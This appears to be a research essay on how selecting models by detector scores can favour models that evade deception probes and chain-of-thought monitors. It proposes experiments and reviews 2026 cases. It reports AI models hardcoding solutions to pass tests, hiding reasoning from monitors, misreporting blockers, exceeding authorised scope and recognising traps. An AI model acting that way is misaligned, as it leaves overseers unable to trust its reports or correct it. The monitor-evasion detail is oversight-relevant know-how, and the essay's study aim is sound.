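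A change in the text can make a detector fail without being a disguise. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On ordinary text, the probes separated honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly. When the answers imitated a style, such as pirate speech or slang, probes on the largest model fell to chance. Probes that had also been trained on four of the styles reached an average AUROC of 0.983 on four others. The company can check for a change of style by comparing the selected model's honest solutions with those of other models. If the scores of its honest solutions have fallen as much as those of its hardcoded solutions, a general change of style is the more likely explanation.

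The company next fits a fresh probe to the selected model's activations, using the hidden tests to label some solutions and keeping others for evaluation. If the fresh probe works, the activations still reveal hardcoding and the old probe measures the wrong direction. Duan found that retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found the same under much stronger optimization pressure. Training against a frozen probe reduced the probe's penalty to zero while the model remained harmful, but a newly fitted probe could still detect the harmfulness.

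Training fresh probes doesn't always restore accuracy. One objective in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* pulled a model's activations towards their own reconstruction, and newly trained probes lost accuracy too, so the information had gone rather than just moved.

A repair that uses no labels may help distinguish drift from selection when an old probe fails but a fresh one works. The fresh probe's success can't settle this, since the concept can stay readable in either case. Duan ran the same texts through the original and updated models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. If such a map restored the company's probe, the representation of hardcoding would probably have moved along with everything else, as expected from drift. If the map failed but a fresh probe worked, that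 representation would have changed differently from the rest, which would be more suspicious.

Finally, the company applies its held-out detectors. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each combination of results, after subtracting the baseline models' results.

| Original probe, on the original model's activations | Fresh probe | Held-out detectors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
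| Alarm | Works | Alarm | The activations changed in a way that affects mainly this probe |
| Clean | Works | Alarm | The text changed in a way that affects mainly this probe |
| Clean | Works | Clean | The text changed in a way that fools several detectors |
| Alarm | Fails | Alarm | Hardcoding has become harder to read from the activations but is still visible elsewhere |

A held-out detector that was blind from the beginning can't provide evidence about selection, so the company has to test each one on the whole pool first. Such blindness is common. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, built deception probes by pairing the same facts with an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive. On a dataset in which a model under pressure contradicts facts it knows, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. A probe built from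 instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697.

The company also has to choose its held-out detectors before it sees the results. The average AUROC over ten datasets rose by 0.032 when Natarajan and colleagues chose one probe using separate validation data, and by 0.108 when they picked the best probe for each dataset afterwards. Picking the best of many probes on the test data brings back the luck that the earlier steps removed, though much of the difference may be real, since probes matched to a known type of deception also did well on synthetic data.

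### The main outcome

The experiment needs one main result, and the best choice is the miss rate of a held-out detector among models that really misbehave. This is the share of misbehaving models for which the detector raises no alarm, whereas the miss rates above were shares of one model's solutions. The company might count a model as misbehaving if it hardcodes at least 10% of its solutions. The detector raises an alarm if it flags a larger share of a model's solutions than it does for 95% of the honest models in the pool.

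The honest models have to resemble the misbehaving ones in other respects. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, a forum post, warns that models trained by different methods may write answers of different lengths and styles, which makes it hard to tell what score is normal. The company can reduce this problem by taking both kinds of model from the same pool.

Selecting models with a detector automatically raises that detector's miss rate on the models selected. Suppose ten models all misbehave equally, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting past the detector. The company keeps the model that looks cleanest to the detector. The chance that at least one model gets past is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so the detector's miss rate rises from 10% across the pool to 65% for the model kept, even though selection has changed none of the models.

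The miss rate on fresh problems returns to 10% if the model got through because of luck in the sample, but stays at 65% if it got through because of a lasting trait, such as writing reassuring comments. In both cases, a held-out detector whose errors are independent of the first detector's would miss 10% of the chosen models. Its miss rate rises only if whatever fooled the first detector also tends to fool the second.

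This makes the main outcome conservative, because it excludes evasion that works only against the selecting detector. The company should therefore also report that detector's miss rate on fresh problems, alongside the rate expected from one-shot selection from the pool.

### How many training runs?

In the example above, the selected model's miss rate was eight points higher than the baseline's. With 300 fresh solutions, of which 90 are hardcoded, the selected model's miss rate has a standard error of about five points. More solutions would reduce the standard error, but the estimate would still cover only one model.

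The unit of analysis is the independent training run, because solutions from one model and checkpoints from one run tend to resemble each other. Treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small, as *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, points out. If solutions from the same model have a correlation of 0.2, then 300 of them carry about as much information about a training method as five solutions from five separate runs.

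Suppose the held-out detector misses 10% of misbehaving models in the shuffled arm and 30% in the detector arm. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, which statisticians call 80% power, and it uses a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of misbehaving runs it needs in each arm is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² ÷ (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 62

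The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The first square root measures the random variation if both arms share the average miss rate of 20%, and the second measures it if the rates are 10% and 30%. With 62 misbehaving runs per arm, the company would expect about six misses in one arm and 19 in the other. An exact test is safer with such small counts and needs around 70 runs per arm.

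Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 199 misbehaving runs per arm. Comparing all six arms with each other also takes more runs, because there are 15 pairs. If the company divides the 5% significance level by 15, telling 10% from 30% takes about 113 runs per arm instead of 62. It can avoid this increase by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the detector arm against the shuffled arm.

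Only misbehaving models count towards the 62. If 40% of the selected models misbehave, the company needs 155 selected models per arm. In the detector arm, each selected model is the winner of a pool, so with ten candidates per pool that arm takes 1,550 training runs.

Related runs increase the required number again. If the selected models come in groups of five that share a recipe, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the number is multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3.

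| Situation | Misbehaving models per arm | Selected models per arm | Training runs for the detector arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All selected models misbehave | 62 | 62 | 620 |
| 40% misbehave | 62 | 155 | 1,550 |
| 40% misbehave, in groups of five that share a recipe | 186 | 465 | 4,650 |
| 5% misbehave | 62 | 1,240 | 12,400 |

Drawing new pools from the same 100 runs doesn't remove the need for more runs. If the company repeatedly draws 50 of its 100 runs and keeps the cleanest, it will keep one of the same seven runs more than 99% of the time. A thousand draws would show precisely what the rule selects from those 100 runs but would provide little evidence about other runs.

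One-shot selection can be tested with a method that needs less data. Because selection leaves the models unchanged, every misbehaving run in the pool can help show whether the second detector misses more of the runs that the first scores as cleaner. The company could compare the cleanest-scoring half of the misbehaving runs with the other half, and would need about 124 misbehaving runs in total to tell a 10% miss rate from a 30% one. This measures the effect of weaker selection than picking the best of ten, and it doesn't work for repeated selection, where earlier choices affect which models exist.

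### What small models can establish

Small models make this many runs practical. The automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study needed half an hour per run, and at that rate 1,550 runs take 775 hours of machine time. Such an experiment could show that selection alone can raise a held-out detector's miss rate, and whether the effect grows over several rounds.

The experiment couldn't show how large the effect would be in a much larger model. In Kumar's experiments, a probe trained on role-played deception had an AUROC of 0.854 on statements that contradict the model's beliefs in a model with 4 billion parameters, but 0.222 in one with 27 billion. Larger models also seemed more vulnerable to changes of style, but that trend disappeared when the probes' training data included varied styles. Researchers who repeat a selection experiment at several model sizes therefore have to check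 that a trend comes from the models and not from the detector's narrow training data.

Results from small models are harder to generalise when they show no evasion. A small model may hardcode openly because it can't write a convincing disguise, and selection can't pick a disguise that no model in the pool has produced.

### Where ground truth runs out

Hardcoding suits this experiment because hidden tests can reveal it. Developers worry more about strategic deception, in which a model deliberately causes a false belief to achieve some end, but no simple test can establish that a model has done this. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

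In one case, a model learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. The model may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. The text fits both explanations, so a researcher can't tell from it whether a detector of deliberate deception should flag it.

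Role-play causes a similar problem. In a common honesty test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and expression, as if it were writing fiction. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. Most of the models judged most of this test's prompt sets much less plausible than prompts from real users.

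Researchers can instead deliberately train a model to misbehave. That gives them a label, but Smith and colleagues doubt that it establishes what the model believes or intends. Fine-tuning may produce only a reflex, and attempts to implant a belief don't always work. If researchers also train the model to hide the belief, they lose the easiest way of checking that it has one. A model trained to misbehave can still show whether a detector finds a behaviour with clear effects, such as hardcoding, but it is weaker evidence about deception that arises without deliberate training.

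A model's chain of thought sometimes states an intention to deceive, which makes those cases easy to label. But if researchers label only those cases as deceptive, they will label all other deception as honest. A detector could then score well by recognising words about deception, and the experiment would miss models that still deceive but have stopped writing such words.

Uncertain labels also make it harder to tell whether a held-out detector is independent. Kumar told models to lie and found that 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive might contain no lie, because the model had answered correctly anyway. The probes scored these answers much like real lies, so they may have been detecting the instruction to lie. Two held-out probes trained this way could both miss a lie that nobody had asked for. The company's hidden tests would reveal this shared failure in the case of hardcoding,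 but most kinds of deception have no equivalent test.

Some developers use misalignment classifiers, which are language models that judge whether a transcript shows deliberate misbehaviour. Searching for transcripts that fool such a classifier tends to produce ambiguous ones. For example, a model might write in its reasoning that nobody will check beyond the visible tests, then write a function that works only for small numbers. The remark about the tests makes the intention clear, and without it the function could be an honest mistake. Selecting models by the classifier's score would favour those that leave the remark out, and human reviewers might then disagree about which transcripts the classifier should have flagged.

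The miss rate of a misalignment classifier is also hard to measure in real use, where nearly all transcripts go unflagged. If one unflagged transcript in 10,000 showed deliberate misbehaviour, a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would have about a 90% chance of finding no example.

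## Why do deployed models provide so little evidence?

Outsiders who study a released AI model usually have only that model and the developer's account of how it was made. If the model evades a detector, they have little chance of finding out whether selection, direct training or something else caused the evasion. In the experiment, by contrast, the coding company can keep every model it trains and check each one with hidden tests.

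### Only the survivors are visible

If a developer announces that a detector flags only 16% of its model's solutions, readers can't tell whether it trained a single model with a recipe that averages 16% or trained 50 with a recipe that averages 29% and picked the one with the lowest rate. The number of failed attempts matters even more when the attempts are related, as in the extreme version of MacDermott's example, where a model that passed after two failures was almost certainly misaligned.

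Developers describe some of their testing in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company had introduced "blocking alignment evaluations", which a model must pass before employees can use it widely as a coding agent. To work out how strongly this internal gate selects, an outsider would need to know how many candidates reached it, how many failed, and what OpenAI changed after each failure.

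The same system card illustrates how selection and direct training can mix. OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment to changes at several stages, including the mix of data in early training and the way it graded the model in reinforcement learning. Choosing the data by comparing the alignment scores of different models would be selection, while including a misalignment detector among the graders would be direct training. The released model carries the effects of both changes, and nobody can separate them by testing it.

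Anthropic found that training in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents had contributed to misaligned behaviour in Claude Opus 4.7, so it left that training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs, an outside evaluator, then ran Opus 4.8 in a simulated retail business and did not see the bad behaviour of earlier models, though the business did worse. This drop in performance suggests that the change altered the model's behaviour rather than just hiding the problem. But an outsider would have to test the training mixtures Anthropic rejected to know whether it chose the mixture that fixed the problem or the one that made it hardest to detect.

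One count of attempts is public. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 made at least 50 attempts, but it worked on an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, not the model Anthropic released.

### Tests that change between releases

An outsider could compare one release with the next, but developers often build new tests around the failures of older models. OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with prompts that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, and it warns that the earlier models' low scores are therefore expected.

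The bias can be very large. Suppose 5% of 10,000 attacks succeed against an old model and 5% succeed against a new one, independently. The developer builds a test from the 500 attacks that beat the old model. The old model resists none of them and the new one resists about 95%, although the two are equally robust. In practice, similar models share many weaknesses, so the false improvement would be smaller.

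During a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then used the hardest tasks from that test to build a honeypot, a trap that gives a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and OpenAI's later model Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, its training may have covered similar situations, or it may have recognised the trap.

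Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added an explanation of how the honeypot relates to Astra's training and identified the evaluations it had built after training. Knowing which evaluations came later is useful because a test that didn't exist during training can't have influenced the weights or the recipe. It could still influence which finished checkpoint OpenAI releases, or how the company trains the next model.

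Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But OpenAI found that Astra's monitorability had decreased, meaning that monitors are less able to detect misbehaviour from what the model writes and does. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

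The flags are hard to interpret when both changes happen at once. Suppose Sol misbehaved seriously in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80. Astra's 40 flags could then mean 50 cases of misbehaviour with the same catch rate, or 100 cases with a catch rate of 40%. Astra also did better in OpenAI's tests of staying within authorised limits, which supports the first reading. The findings on monitorability come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do but are weaker evidence of what it does unprompted.

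Even if the catch rate did fall, the blocking evaluations would be only one possible cause. A more capable model may be better at controlling what it writes, regardless of what its developer selects for. Astra also uses a new technique called recurrent depth, although OpenAI says this accounts for little or none of the decrease.

### Accidental training against the chain of thought

A developer may also train against a detector without knowing it. If the grader in reinforcement learning can read the model's chain of thought, it may give a lower score when the reasoning reveals a plan to cheat, and the model can learn to leave the plan out. Many developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from the grader.

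According to Redwood Research, Anthropic failed at least twice to keep a model's chain of thought hidden from the reward. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed the chain of thought in about 8% of episodes (attempts at a task). The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

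These percentages can amount to a lot of feedback. In a run of a million episodes, for example, 8% would be 80,000, close to the 102,400 responses in the runs by Wong and colleagues, whose models learned to evade probes and judges. Those researchers deliberately used their detectors to penalise cheating, whereas Anthropic's graders had other purposes, so the pressure against honest reasoning was probably weaker in Anthropic's training. But choosing one of 20 checkpoints uses the detector's scores only once, so even the smaller error, at up to 100 episodes in a million, would have given the reward more chances to shape the reasoning than selection does.

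If a monitor catches less of Mythos Preview's misbehaviour than it did of an older model's, researchers cannot attribute the difference to selection. An uncontaminated baseline is also hard to find, because Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 all had exposures of their own. Developers also sometimes start a new model's reasoning with examples from an old one, and Redwood Research warns that the new model could then partly inherit obfuscated thinking. That model might look evasive even if no grader had ever read its chain of thought.

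Anthropic's account does offer one way to measure the damage. It said the larger error "was isolated to three specific sub-domains of our environment mix", which were computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. A commenter on Redwood's post wondered whether the model's control over its chain of thought differs between these areas and software engineering. If monitors lost more accuracy in the affected areas than elsewhere, direct training would be a likely cause. A similar loss everywhere would be harder to interpret, since a habit learned on office tasks may spread to programming.

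Redwood guesses that the accidents aren't the main reason Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning in the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. The models don't distinguish strongly between the space for reasoning and the space for the answer, and sometimes they reason in the answer. Training that rewards a polished answer may therefore also affect how they write in the chain of thought. If that is right, a developer could indirectly train against the chain of thought even if no grader sees it.

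The larger error would have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggests checking 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% contain a chain of thought, the chance of missing all of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. For the smaller error, the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. Raising that to 95% would have required about 30,000 examples. A better test for rare errors is to change only the chain of thought in an episode and see whether the reward changes, which software can do on a large scale.

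Redwood doesn't regard the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, and also notes that Anthropic relied little on the chain of thought in its risk report. The same post says that selecting against reward hacking that developers have observed may push a model towards hacking that is more likely to go undetected. However, Anthropic's models can't provide evidence of whether this happens, because they underwent so much accidental training.

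### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, and that in some of them it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

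OpenAI tested a finished model, disliked the results and kept the model from the public, which is a clear case of selection at release. The tests caught the misbehaviour, so this was not evasion. It would be evasion if a developer released a model because similar tests had missed its misbehaviour, but the public would be unlikely to hear of it at the time.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved in another way, becoming less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. Training for persistence may therefore have caused some of the overreach. If so, the model got worse at respecting limits without any pressure from a misalignment detector.

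OpenAI rejected the release but kept the underlying model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, relaying the Wall Street Journal's report, describes plans for more reinforcement learning on the same base, to produce later GPT-6 models. Digital Trends adds that OpenAI wanted to find out what had caused the regression. The rejection could influence later models in several ways:

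- If OpenAI rewards the model for doing well on the tests it failed, it is training directly against them.
- If OpenAI changes its data or settings and tests again, it is selecting repeatedly.
- If it continues from the rejected weights, any habit of misreporting is already there, and further training may remove the habit or make it less visible.

The next version arrived on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a new version of the model, which leaves open whether OpenAI trained it from the rejected weights. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems for part of the seven weeks in between. The pause would have limited the time for repeated rounds, but OpenAI could still have had many candidates if it had saved many checkpoints.

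According to OpenAI's summary of its tests, quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) probably concerns this failing. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 at evading monitors that read the chain of thought.

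GPT-6.2 provides little evidence that selection caused evasion. OpenAI rejected its predecessor, GPT-6.1, for misreporting its work, and GPT-6.2 then passed despite being harder to monitor than GPT-6, the last released version. But OpenAI's tests did detect GPT-6.2's omissions, so it was not evading them on that point. Testing for an effect of selection also requires comparing GPT-6.2's monitorability with that of the rejected GPT-6.1, not GPT-6. Press accounts describe GPT-6.1's failures without giving rates. Monitorability had also already fallen between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6, before OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1.

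### How much have internal measurements counted?

Selection can favour models that evade a detector only if the detector's scores affect which models people choose. Neel Nanda doubts that measurements of model internals have had much effect so far. He has pointed out that Anthropic began mentioning interpretability in its system cards only very recently, and he considers its uses there experimental, with no important conclusion depending on them. He also knows of no lie detector he would trust. If he is right, probes may have looked robust in deployed models because hardly anyone has used their scores to select models.

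Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 suggests that this is starting to change. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model's chain of thought contained speculation about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic then used a tool that translates activations into text, and found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes and signs of exploiting that knowledge in about 0.5%. Anthropic concluded that "chain-of-thought alone may not be sufficient" for monitoring this behaviour. The 0.5% included cases Anthropic considered benign, and it was an average over training, so the rate in the finished model could differ.

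The internal evidence also had weaknesses. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, the model became moderately more likely to deceive and to help with misuse. But suppressing a meaningless pattern, which should have made no difference, could reduce the model's remarks about being tested by about as much. This supports Nanda's description of such methods as experimental. The findings, which appear in the Opus 4.8 system card, informed Anthropic's assessment but did not stop the model's release.

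OpenAI has used probes for the narrower purpose of spotting refusals in its biology tests for GPT-6 Astra. It counted those refusals as successes to estimate the most the model might be capable of. This gives probes some weight in a decision about dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI was not using them to look for misalignment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites the fall in Astra's monitorability as a reason to develop auditing techniques "beyond examining the model's chain of thought". The failures reported for GPT-6.1 Astra all concerned what the model did and how it described its work.

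The best-documented decisions of 2026 therefore selected mainly for models that pass behavioural tests. Internal measurements have become more prominent, but there is little public evidence that developers have used them to reject a model.

That could change quickly. Nanda expects developers to be slow to put internal measurements into training, because changing a large, delicate training system takes a lot of work. A commenter disagreed, and thought it would take a few days at most. Selection needs even less work, since a developer can run a probe on saved checkpoints without touching the training software. An engineer could also look at probe scores informally and favour one checkpoint over another, which would create selection pressure even if no system card mentioned it.

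### Records that would make real cases informative

Some of the missing information is easy to keep. The proposals below combine Redwood's remedies for accidental training with what the controlled experiment requires, and the table applies them to OpenAI's two models.

| Record | What it could show about GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|
| Log of candidates and scores | How many versions OpenAI tested between the two, and which results it saw before changing anything |
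| Detector sealed until release | Whether GPT-6.2 also looks acceptable on a test that had no part in its development |
| Retained rejected checkpoints | Whether GPT-6.2 misreports less than GPT-6.1, or does so in ways that the original tests miss |
| Outside access | Whether people who don't work for OpenAI reach the same results |

The log would list every candidate with its recipe, random seed and parent checkpoint. It would also record each detector score, when somebody first saw it and what decision followed, even for informal checks. An outsider could then calculate what one-shot selection should have produced and see where repeated selection began. The log should also include samples of what the graders received, so that a later reader can rule out accidental training of the kind that affected Anthropic's models. The developer could regularly publish a cryptographic fingerprint of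 the log, which would reveal any later change without disclosing the contents.

A sealed detector is kept out of model selection as well as training. OpenAI had a held-out attacker, one that had not generated any training data, write half of the prompts in its main jailbreak tests. That protects the test from direct training, but a developer could still use the results to choose among checkpoints. To seal a detector, the developer would set its test problems and alarm threshold in advance and give it to an outside group, which would run it once, after the final choice of model. If it raised an alarm and the developer went back to training, that detector would no longer be sealed, so the next candidate would need a new one.

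The sealed detector's mistakes should also differ from those of the detectors the developer uses. Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.8 ran about 2,600 sessions and used two other models, Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7, one to question Opus 4.8 and the other to score its behaviour. These models are closely related to each other and to Opus 4.8, so they may miss the same things. Detectors built outside the company would therefore make it easier to meet Kokotajlo's demand for a test that developers never train on.

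Keeping rejected checkpoints takes little storage by the standards of a large developer. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would need two petabytes. Keeping them secure is harder. OpenAI encrypts its Astra checkpoints because the model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, and a rejected model may be just as capable and less obedient. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping a random sample of rejected checkpoints under the same protection. It should not keep only those that came closest to passing, because they may be unusually good at hiding misbehaviour.

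Outside researchers could test both released and rejected models without having copies of the weights. They could send tests to the developer, watch them run on its machines and receive the results. Outside involvement has already helped with one of the cases above. Redwood Research credits METR, an independent evaluation group, and Anthropic with clearing up what had happened with Opus 4. Asianet Newsable reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification, but verifying only the released models would leave the rejected ones unexamined.

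Even complete records would contain only a few cases, because a developer may release only a handful of major models a year. The experiment needed dozens of misbehaving models per arm. Real cases would be most useful for checking whether effects found in small models also appear in large ones. For that, one well-documented rejection, with the failed model still available for testing, could be more useful than many system cards about models that passed.
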